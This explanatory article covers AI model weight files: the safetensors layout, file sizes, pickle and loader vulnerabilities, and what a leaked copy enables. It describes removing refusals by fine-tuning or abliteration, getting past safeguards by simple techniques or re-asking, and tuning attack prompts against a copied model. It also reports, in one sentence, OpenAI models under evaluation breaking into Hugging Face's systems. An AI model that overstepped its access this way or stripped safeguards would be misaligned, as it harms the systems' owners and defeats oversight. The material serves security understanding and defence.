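# AI model weight files: security risks, accidental exposure and how to prevent it

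## What a weight file contains

An AI model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it learned in training. When someone types a question to a chatbot, a program turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The code for those steps is fairly short and often public, while the weights hold what the model learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs.

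Large models have billions of weights, which developers keep in files. Someone who copies a complete set and has the matching code can run the model on their own computers and alter it. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but copying its files costs very little. That difference causes much of the trouble with weight files. An exposure means that outsiders could read private files, a leak means that a copy got out, and a theft means that someone took a copy without permission. An exposure does not always lead to a leak.

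Training begins with random weights and adjusts them in small steps. Developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints. *Loading models*, a guide from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, distinguishes the checkpoint from the architecture, the model's skeleton of layers and operations. BERT, an older language model from Google, is an architecture, and `bert-base-uncased` is one checkpoint for it. One architecture can have any number of checkpoints, so a developer's storage may hold many more versions of a model than the public uses.

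An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the files for download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the files private and lets people use the model through an app or a programming interface. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed-weight model, meaning train it further on their own examples, without releasing the files. Open-weight models are usually less open than open-source models, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data.

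### Buckets, hubs and keys

Companies commonly keep files of this size in cloud storage services such as Amazon S3, which hold files in named containers called buckets. Each bucket has its own rules on who may read, list or add files, and a single rule can open it to everyone on the internet.

A model hub is a website that hosts model files in repositories, which are folders with a record of every change. The most popular is Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) counted 996,939 model repositories there in August 2024. The owner of a repository can make it public or private. Some repositories are gated, which means people can find them but must ask permission to download the files.

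Programs use access keys, or tokens, to open private buckets and repositories. An access key is a secret string that lets a program act with the permissions of the key's owner. The service usually can't tell the owner from a stranger who found the string in published code.

### The safetensors layout

Developers arrange a model's weights in tensors, which are grids of numbers. A tensor can be a list, a table with rows and columns, or a block with three or more dimensions. A large model has hundreds or thousands of named tensors, and a weight file has to record which numbers belong to each one.

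Hugging Face released the safetensors format for this purpose in September 2022, as a replacement for pickle, an older format whose files can run code when someone loads them. The specification, in Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, is short. A file has three parts:

1. Eight bytes that hold a whole number, N, the length of the header. The least significant byte comes first.
2. N bytes of header, written in JSON, a plain-text notation for names and values. For every tensor the header gives the type of number, the shape of the grid, and two offsets that mark where the tensor's data begins and ends.
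3. The numbers themselves, one tensor after another, row by row, with nothing in between.

The offsets count from the start of the third part, and the end offset is the position just after the tensor's last byte. The header may also contain one entry named `__metadata__` for free-form notes, which must be text.

A very small file can be worked out by hand. Suppose a model has two tensors. Tensor "a" is a list of two 32-bit numbers. Each takes 4 bytes, so "a" needs 8 bytes and runs from offset 0 to offset 8. Tensor "b" is a table of 2 rows and 3 columns of 16-bit numbers. That makes six numbers of 2 bytes each, 12 bytes in all, from offset 8 to offset 20. The header is then:

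```
{"a":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,8]},"b":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[8,20]}}
```

This text is 110 bytes long. The specification allows spaces at the end of the header, and the library's source code (*tensor.rs* on docs.rs) uses them to pad the header to a multiple of 8 bytes. Here it adds two spaces, so N is 112 and the whole file is 8 + 112 + 20 = 140 bytes.

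| Bytes, counting from 0 | Content |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | N: the byte 112, then seven zeros |
| 8–117 | The header text |
| 118–119 | Two spaces |
| 120–127 | Tensor "a": two numbers of 4 bytes |
| 128–139 | Tensor "b": six numbers of 2 bytes |

If "a" holds the numbers 1 and 2, bytes 120 to 127 are 0, 0, 128, 63, 0, 0, 0, 64. Nothing in those eight bytes marks them as weights or as "a", so a program needs the header to interpret them.

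To fetch "b" without reading "a", a program reads N, adds 8 to find that the data starts at byte 120, adds the offset of "b", which is also 8, and reads 12 bytes from byte 128. This is useful for big models that run on several chips, because each chip needs only some of the tensors. Hugging Face reports that the format cut the time to load BLOOM, a large open model, onto eight graphics processors from ten minutes to 45 seconds.

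Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows part of the header of a weight file for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One tensor is a list of 768 32-bit numbers with offsets 223,154,176 and 223,157,248. The offsets differ by 3,072 bytes, which is 768 numbers at 4 bytes each.

The same guide shows how to read a header over the web without downloading the weights. One request fetches the first 8 bytes, and a second fetches the N bytes after them. The Hugging Face site uses this method to display details of the models it hosts. The method also works on a file that someone has made public by mistake, so a stranger can read the name, type and shape of every tensor. That is often enough to recognise the kind of model and work out its size. A company that finds a stray file can use the same method to check whether the file is its own.

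### What the format leaves out

The specification has no encryption, no access rule, no signature and no built-in checksum.

Anyone who can read a safetensors file can read every weight in it. The bucket, hub or disk that stores the file controls who can read it, and those controls do not carry over to copies stored elsewhere. The `__metadata__` entry can hold a label such as "confidential", but the library does not interpret it. Encryption and signing are available through separate formats and tools.

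The library checks that a file is well formed. According to docs.rs, it stops with an error if the header is longer than 100 million bytes, if a tensor does not start exactly where the previous one ended, if a tensor's length does not fit its shape and type, or if 8 + N + the length of the data does not equal the length of the file. These checks catch a broken download, so the 140-byte file above will not load if only 130 bytes arrive.

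These checks do not catch a changed weight. According to the specification, the library does not check tensor values, which may even be infinite or "not a number". Someone could alter any of the last 20 bytes of the small file, by accident or on purpose, and it would still be 140 bytes long and load normally. To notice the change, a recipient needs the original file's hash from a separate source. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes.

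Safetensors files also lack a fixed opening marker. In many formats, every file begins with the same few bytes so that programs can recognise it, but a safetensors file begins with N, which varies. To sort thousands of model files by format, Casey and colleagues read the first eight bytes as a number n and tested whether the next n bytes were valid JSON. A company searching its own storage for forgotten weights would need a similar test unless it relied on file names.

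The file also lacks the model's architecture, because the format stores only numbers and their labels, not code. To run the model, a user needs a configuration file with settings such as the number of layers, and the code that performs the operations in each layer. Language models also need a vocabulary file for turning text into numbers. These small files are usually in the same hub repository as the weights, or in a public software library. A leaked weight file is less convenient to use without them, but their absence offers little protection because the header lists the name and shape of every tensor.

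### Shards, index files and size

Developers usually split a large model's weights across several files, called shards. Each shard is a complete safetensors file with its own header. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, automatically splits checkpoints larger than 50 GB, and users can change this limit.

The library also writes an index file, `model.safetensors.index.json`, alongside the shards. It has two entries: `metadata`, which gives the total size in bytes, and `weight_map`, which lists every tensor and the shard that holds it. In Hugging Face's example, the model has six shards, with its first layer in `model-00001-of-00006.safetensors` and its output layer in `model-00006-of-00006.safetensors`.

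The shards matter far more for security than the index because they contain the weights. An outsider who gets one shard of six has only some of the layers and cannot run the model as it stands. An outsider with all six can quickly rebuild a missing index from the tensor names in the shards' headers. The index alone reveals only the model's size and tensor names.

The size of a set of weight files follows from a simple rule:

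size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each takes up 140 GB. At 4 bits each, it takes up 35 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Storing each weight with fewer bits is called quantization, and it loses some accuracy. In practice, the 4-bit file is somewhat larger than 35 GB, because most quantization methods also store scaling factors for small groups of weights.

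The file sizes of published models closely match the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Hugging Face lists GPT-2 with 137,022,720 parameters at 32 bits, which gives 548 MB. BLOOM has 176,247,271,424 at 16 bits, or about 352 GB. Some models mix number types, so each type must be calculated separately. GPT-NeoX-20B, for instance, has about 20.6 billion 16-bit numbers and 185 million 8-bit ones. The header adds at most 100 MB per file, and normally far less.

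The same rule gives the number of weights from the file size. The six-shard example totals 28,966,928,384 bytes, which would be about 7.24 billion weights at 4 bytes each or 14.48 billion at 2 bytes each. The header lists the number type, which shows which count is correct.

### Pickle and GGUF

Two other formats are common. Pickle is Python's older way of saving objects, and it was long the default for PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training models. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved object, which is how a malicious file can run code. Pickled weight files are often named `pytorch_model.bin` or end in `.pt`, `.pth`, `.ckpt` or `.pkl`.

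GGUF is a format for running models with GGML, a software library popular with people who run models on their own machines. According to its specification (copied in Debian's *gguf.md*), the format is designed to keep all the information needed to load a model in a single file. A GGUF file starts with the letters "GGUF", followed by a version number, a list of settings that includes the architecture, a description of each tensor, and the weights. The format supports many quantized number types, and developers can split very large models into shards in this format too.

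A GGUF file is therefore closer to a complete working copy than a safetensors file of the same model. The GGUF specification also recommends descriptive file names. For example, `Grok-100B-v1.0-Q4_0-00003-of-00009.gguf` gives the model's name, size, version and quantization method, and shows that the file is the third of nine shards.

The same weights can exist in more than one format at once. Hugging Face has a tool that converts PyTorch files to safetensors and offers the new file to the repository's owner. Casey and colleagues found that many moves to safetensors came through this tool, though most owners ignored its offers. An owner who accepts gets a second file with the same weights, and anyone who later withdraws the model must remove both.

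### Who runs the format

Safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face, but the company no longer owns it. Hugging Face announced in *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (April 8, 2026) that the project had moved to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and code repository and governs the project. Hugging Face's two core maintainers still lead the daily work.

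The move did not change the format, and existing files load as before. The maintainers are working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch itself can save models as safetensors, which would remove one of the main reasons people still produce pickle files. They also plan to speed up loading onto specialised chips and formally support more kinds of quantization. The published plans do not include encryption, signatures or checksums.

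## What someone can do with a copied weight file

A developer whose weights leak still has its own copy and can keep selling its service, but it loses control over who runs the model and what they do with it. How serious that is depends on the model, which file leaked, and what the person who has it could already get elsewhere.

### Running the model without paying for its training

Most of the money spent developing a leading model goes on work other than its final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that were never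 released. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their figures when they went public.

In Poleg's chart of Epoch AI data, updated to July 2026, the most expensive single training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, which came out in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026.

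A thief who copies a weight file gets the result of the developer's spending on the model, including whatever the failed experiments contributed to the final design. The file does not include the training data, the training code or the record of what failed, and a rival would want all three to build the next model. The copy therefore saves a rival much less money on the next model than on the one it copied.

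*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that for many providers the trained model is the entire product, and argues that a competitor could serve a stolen copy at negligible marginal cost. The competitor would acquire the model at negligible cost, but would still need chips and electricity to serve every answer.

### Removing the refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack. That training changes the weights, so anyone who has the weights can undo it.

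Further training can weaken a model's refusals even by accident. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests in which seven chat models were trained further on harmless data. Most runs used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. With Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, refusals weakened in all 21 runs, and compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Training that adjusted all the weights weakened refusals more, leaving models that complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests. Data for narrow tasks mostly had little effect, although one set of school mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model. Compliance varied by as much as 26 points between runs that differed only in their random starting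 point.

Someone with a copied weight file can also remove most of the model's refusals. *Kimi K2.5*, a machine-written summary of an independent safety evaluation, reports that one tester cut that open-weight model's refusals from 100% to 5% while preserving its core abilities. This took about ten hours of work and less than $500 of computing. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing refusals at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a stronger open-weight model that Z.ai released in 2026. Both amounts are tiny compared with the cost of training.

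A second method, called abliteration, needs no further training. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a pattern in a model's internal activity can determine whether it refuses a request. Someone with the weights can find this pattern by comparing the model's activity on harmful and harmless requests, then edit the weights to suppress it. This took some expertise until November 2025, when a free tool called Heretic made it possible with a single typed command.

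10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that people uploaded about 89 newly modified models a month to Hugging Face before Heretic's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

Estimates of the total vary:

| Source | Period | Count on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) | To March 2025 | 11,598 uncensored models, out of more than 700,000 |
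| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies |
| Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* | July 2026 | More than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" |

The counts use different definitions and search methods, so together they do not show a trend. They also cannot include models that someone altered and kept private. The models counted in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had about 179 million downloads in total, an average of 15,461 each, though each of the ten most popular had more than 2.5 million.

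Many of these users mean no harm. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that the tool "turns a model into an answering machine". 10a Labs looked at 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

All these figures come from open-weight models, because their weights are publicly available. The methods work on weights in general, so they would probably also remove the refusals from a leaked closed-weight model, though its size would be the main obstacle.

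### Running it out of the developer's sight

Besides the model's own refusals, the developer of a closed-weight model can use separate input and output filters, keep logs, check who its customers are and close accounts. These additional protections are part of the service and are not in the model's weight files. Some developers publish filters alongside open weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone running the model can trivially switch them off.

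Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, so it has an interest in this result. The UK's AI Security Institute has no such interest, and safeguards also rarely hindered its tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers simply asked again.

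Those safeguards limit access to considerable hacking abilities. Vonk recounts that Anthropic asked GLM-5.3 to build complete attacks on known bugs in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56. In another test, a researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. A provider that monitors its service might notice a day of work like that, but it can't monitor a copy running on a private machine.

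### Attacking the live service and recovering training data

A copy can also help someone attack the service it came from. Users of a live service see only its answers and may lose their accounts if they repeatedly try to break its rules. An attacker with the weights can calculate how each small change to a prompt affects the chance of a forbidden answer, and let a program improve the prompt over thousands of rounds. The attacker then tries the finished prompt on the live service.

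Testing attack prompts on a copied model works best while the service still runs the same version. A later version may respond differently, and the service's filters may block a prompt that works on the model alone. Those filters are often AI models too, with their own weight files. If a developer stores both sets of files in the same bucket, a single leak could expose both, and an attacker could then test prompts against the model and filters together.

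The weights may also reveal some of the training data. Models sometimes memorize passages, especially ones that appeared many times in training, and can reproduce them word for word. Someone with a copy can search for these passages by running millions of prompts with no output filter. They can also measure the probability the model assigns to a particular document's exact wording, which helps show whether the document was in the training data.

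Most of the training data can't be recovered from a weight file, because the file is too small to hold it. Large models train on trillions of tokens, which are word fragments of about four characters in English. Ten trillion tokens come to about 40,000 GB of text, while a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight. The risk is greater for a model fine-tuned on a small private collection, such as medical records or customer emails, especially if training repeated the same texts many times.

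### Why a release cannot be reversed

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI took the faulty version out of use by restoring the earlier one. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If someone finds a serious fault in that model, OpenAI can publish a better version but cannot make anyone delete the old one.

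According to 10a Labs, other people also repackage each uncensored model 2.4 times on average, usually in a smaller format that runs on home computers. They made about 1,800 such copies of one producer's 192 models, more than nine per model. These copies are in other people's accounts and on other sites, so removing the original does not affect them.

Hubs can make modified models harder to find by acting against a few busy accounts, but this doesn't affect files that people have already downloaded. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, and one of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face.

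A leak of private weights may begin with a single outsider. That person may agree to delete the files, but the developer has to trust that they did.

### What different files are worth

The versions of a model that a developer keeps differ in value. The sizes below again assume 70 billion weights.

| File | Approximate size | Usable alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model, 16-bit | 140 GB | Yes |
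| Mid-training checkpoint, 16-bit | 140 GB, often with much larger records for resuming training | Yes, but unpolished |
| Quantized copy, 4-bit | 35 GB or a little more | Yes |
| LoRA add-on | About 1 GB | No |

The finished model is the most valuable version and the most widely copied. Jain and colleagues note that during training the weights change constantly and stay on a few tightly managed groups of machines. Once training ends, the provider copies the finished weights to many rented machines in other companies' data centres, where they may stay for months.

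A mid-training checkpoint is harder to value. Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a huge body of text, and in post-training, it learns to follow instructions and reason through problems. A checkpoint from the end of pre-training has been through nearly all of that stage but no post-training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost around $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the newer techniques behind reasoning models, a model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could have matched its performance.

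The missing post-training stage can therefore take little computing and still make a very large difference. A skilled team could do this training itself, and would have fewer refusals to remove. An amateur would have a model that continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training also accounts for a growing share of progress, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), so an unfinished checkpoint may be worth relatively less than it used to be.

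The accuracy lost in quantization does little to protect the developer. 10a Labs found that programmers mostly build on compressed versions because they are easy to run. Sometimes the compressed version is the official one. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) lists the official weights of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as MXFP4, a 4-bit format. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and is a download of about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast. That works out at about 4.5 bits per weight.

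A LoRA add-on is small because it stores the changes to a layer as two narrow tables of numbers. Suppose the layer's original table is 4,096 by 4,096, or 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA training leaves that table unchanged and produces two narrow ones, of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. The program multiplies these together to get a table of the original shape, then adds it to the original. The narrow tables hold 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% as many as the original.

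The add-on is nearly useless without the model it belongs to. If that model is closed-weight, an outsider with only the add-on learns little more than the size of the model's layers. If it is open-weight, anyone can download it, so the add-on is the only private part. For a company that has fine-tuned a public model on its own data, a 1 GB add-on may be as sensitive as the full model.

### Why a copy may be worth less than it seems

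Large models need expensive hardware to run. Kimi K3's files would fill 20 graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each, before allowing for any working memory. A closed-weight model may also need its developer's own code to run, and writing a replacement takes expertise. These obstacles would stop most people who came across such a file by chance.

These obstacles would not stop a rival AI company or a government. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets as the field's top priority. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security.

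The obstacles don't protect small models either, since a 35 GB file runs on a good desktop computer. One capable thief could also serve many customers. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects a black market to develop for access to strong open-weight models, like those for malware and stolen passwords. A stolen model could be sold the same way.

Models also become outdated quickly, and open-weight models are only months behind closed-weight ones. AISI compared their hacking skills by giving them 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and having them attack simulated company networks. One of these networks required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched the best closed-weight models of four months earlier on the short tasks. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as a model released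 almost seven months before it. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

Its successor, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap further on some tests. It came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building browser attacks about five months after Anthropic announced that model. It did less well on longer operations, completing 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model but still short of the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) had already concluded in June that such progress leaves little point in restricting closed models.

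This argument is strong for a closed-weight model that has been on sale for a year, because a criminal could probably download an equally good model legally and for free. It is much weaker for a new model, and weakest for one that the developer has decided not to release. A few months' lead matters a great deal if defenders use it. Fasano and colleagues say that the organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If the weights had leaked on the first day, attackers could have started looking at the same time. AISI also warns that its result covers only hacking and does not show that open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

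As a copied model ages, its commercial value falls faster than the danger it poses. Customers move to better models, so a rival gains little from an old one. But a model that could build a working attack last year can still build it, and the attack becomes less useful only as its targets' defences improve.

Rivals can also catch up by training on a model's answers, a method called distillation that requires only an account. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. It is uncertain how much distillation helps. Companies that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their budget on final training runs. MiniMax's spending fits that pattern but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

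Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, makes theft less tempting for a competitor that already has a strong model. But it produces an imitation, requires further training, and is impossible with a model that outsiders cannot use. The developer can also detect it and close the accounts involved. Someone with the weights can generate as many answers as their hardware allows and see the probability the model assigns to every word.

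More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found no serious attacks publicly attributed to it (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and when attackers run a model privately, no provider has logs that could show which model they used.

### Publishing weights on purpose

Many developers publish their weights deliberately, and AISI lists the benefits of this as well as the risks. Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their work, and pay only for computing. The developer also cannot change or withdraw the model, which is an advantage to someone who has built a product on it. Vonk recommends local models for that reason.

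Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to use. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

Safety research benefits too, because some of it requires looking inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study a model close to the best of its time. A model that finds software bugs helps defenders as well as attackers, especially defenders whom the makers of closed models have not given early access.

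A leak brings few of these benefits. A developer that plans to publish can first test the model, filter dangerous material out of its training data and warn the people most likely to be affected. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). A leak allows no such preparation. If the finder keeps the files private, they can use the model in secret while researchers and the public gain nothing.

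## What can happen when a weight file is opened

A malicious weight file can harm the person who opens it by running a hidden program on their computer. A separate risk is that a private file reaches outsiders, which harms its owner. Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to prevent hidden programs from running, so a safetensors file is much safer to open than a pickle file. The format does not prevent copying, so safetensors files are as easy to steal as pickle files.

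A program that starts when a developer opens a stranger's model can usually read whatever that developer can read, including private weights and access keys. *Never a dill moment*, a 2021 article by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an altered PyTorch model that, as soon as it loaded, listed the files in the user's current folder and sent them to a remote server.

### Why a pickle file can run code

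A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding a saved object, which can be anything from a list of numbers to a whole model with its layers and settings. Python loads the file by carrying out those instructions.

Most of these instructions are harmless, such as "make an empty list" or "add this number to it". But some objects can only be rebuilt by calling a function, so pickle also has an instruction that imports a function by name and another that calls it with inputs stored in the file. An ordinary model file uses them to call, for example, the PyTorch function that turns stored bytes into a tensor. An attacker can use the same two instructions to call a function that runs operating-system commands.

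Those commands run while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model, and with the permissions of the person who loaded it. The model can still work afterwards, so the user may notice nothing. Researchers have publicised the danger since 2011, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). Malicious pickle models on Hugging Face have stolen passwords and keys, and opened connections through which an attacker could control the computer.

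Loading a safetensors file does not start a program, because the format has no way to import or call a function. Someone could still fill the file with bad numbers, which would make the model give bad answers.

Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% contained a pickle file. Repositories with only pickle models had more than 400 million downloads a month. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports that users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle files and about 900,000 safetensors files over six months.

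Many of those pickle files do not hold weights. The Transformers library, for example, saves the training settings in a pickle file called `training_args.bin`, and people who fine-tune a model often upload it along with the safetensors weights. Others convert their weights to safetensors but keep the old pickle version. A repository with safetensors weights can therefore still contain a file that is dangerous to open.

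### The 2023 audit

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, hired Trail of Bits to review the safetensors library in 2023. Two consultants worked on the review from March 20 to March 24. They read the code, ran automated checks and tested the library with randomly generated data (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*).

They reported ten problems: three of medium severity, three low, three informational and one unrated. They rated none as high severity, and none gave a safetensors file a way to run code.

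The most notable problem was that the library accepted extra data after the last tensor. An attacker could have added a second file there, so that one program would read the result as a safetensors model and another as something else. To illustrate this, the auditors published their report as a PDF that was also a valid ZIP archive containing four example files.

A header could also list the same tensor name twice. Hugging Face's library rejected such headers, but some other programs kept the first entry and others kept the last, so the same file could have loaded as two different models depending on the program.

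The unrated problem was in the tool that converts PyTorch files to safetensors. The tool has to load a pickle file to convert it, and loading a malicious one could run the code inside it.

Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten problems by April 26, 2023. The loader now rejects a file with extra data at the end. Hugging Face left the tenth problem, tensors with no numbers in them, because PyTorch and other libraries produce such tensors and a stricter rule would have broken existing models. For the conversion tool, the fix consisted only of a warning and a request for confirmation. The auditors also recommended a fixed opening marker, a version number and a replacement for JSON, but the format has none of these today.

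An attack in November 2026 showed the value of rejecting extra data. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models that had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Two of them contained a Windows program for remotely controlling a computer, placed after the last tensor. Software that runs GGUF models ignores data there, whereas the safetensors loader would have refused a file with data after the last tensor.

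The attached program could not start by itself, so the attacker also changed the model's chat template, a small script that arranges each conversation into the text the model reads. The altered template made the model begin its answers with a command for the user to run that unpacked the hidden program. Models in safetensors format also have chat templates, stored in a separate file, which an attacker could change in the same way.

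### Code that comes with the weights

The auditors examined one library, which only reads and writes tensors. Using a model also requires software that builds its layers, and that software takes instructions from other files in the repository. Most of the serious flaws that researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 were in this surrounding software.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found one such flaw in three libraries: NeMo from NVIDIA, Uni2TS from Salesforce, and FlexTok from Apple and a Swiss university. All three passed a model's settings to Hydra, a tool that builds parts of a program from their names. The developers expected the settings to name parts of a model, but Hydra accepts the name of any Python function. Altered settings could therefore run an attacker's code, a weakness very similar to the one in pickle.

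Uni2TS and FlexTok work only with safetensors files, but this did not protect their users. An attacker targeting Uni2TS would have put their text in the settings file next to the weights. FlexTok could also read settings from the `__metadata__` entry inside the safetensors file. The safetensors library correctly handled that entry as plain text, but FlexTok then passed it to Hydra.

Unit 42 told the developers about the flaw in April 2025, and all three libraries now accept only names on an approved list. FlexTok's developers made the change in June and Salesforce in July, while NVIDIA fixed NeMo in version 2.3.2. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no attacks that used the flaw. It found that models on Hugging Face use more than a hundred Python libraries, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way, though not all of those are vulnerable. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells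 a product that looks for such problems.

Some models need code that no standard library contains, so their repositories include Python scripts. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run these scripts only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option to true. Researchers found several ways to bypass this option in 2026.

Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, described flaws in diffusers, a Hugging Face library for models that generate images, video and sound. It has about 7 million downloads a month. The library looked for custom code in one step and loaded the model in a later one, and the two steps did not always examine the same files. The researchers found two ways to exploit this:

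- A script with a certain file name passed the check, and the library then ran it. The model still worked normally, so the user had little reason to be suspicious.
- An attacker could change the settings between the two steps. The gap was only about 0.3 seconds and existed only when someone downloaded the model afresh. It would have been useless against one chosen person, but the owner of a popular repository could have made the change again and again and caught some of the people downloading it.

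Another researcher reported three more variants, including one in which the library skipped the check because the user was loading a model from their own disk. Hugging Face fixed all of these in diffusers 0.38.0, released on April 30, 2026, by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani published the details on July 27, so anyone who had updated by then already had the fix.

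The Transformers library had similar flaws. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports that a malicious settings file could run code even when the user had set `trust_remote_code` to false. *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. GCVE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) lists a separate flaw in version 5.2.0, in the code for LightGlue, an image-matching model. In that code, the library read `trust_remote_code` from the repository's own settings, which could override the user's choice to set it to false.

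Zaban and Shani also found that a repository's owner could replace its script just after a user had approved it. Transformers prints a warning but runs the new script anyway. Users can avoid this by pinning a revision, which means naming the exact version to download.

Datasets can carry the same danger as models. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face saw no sign of tampering with public models.

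### Why a safer format is not enough

A weights-only format needs separate code to run the model, so some developers prefer formats that describe the whole model in a single file. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues examined two such formats whose developers present them as secure: the format of Keras, a library for building neural networks, and Skops, which stores models made with the scikit-learn library. Both describe the model in JSON.

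The researchers found six previously unknown flaws, three in each project, each of which could let a model file run code. The text in these files names the Python parts that the loader should build, so safety depends on how carefully the loader checks each name. After the first flaw, Keras's developers limited which modules a file could name. The researchers got around the limit using functions inside Keras itself, so the developers tightened it. In another case, Keras ignored its `safe_mode` option without warning when it loaded files in an older format.

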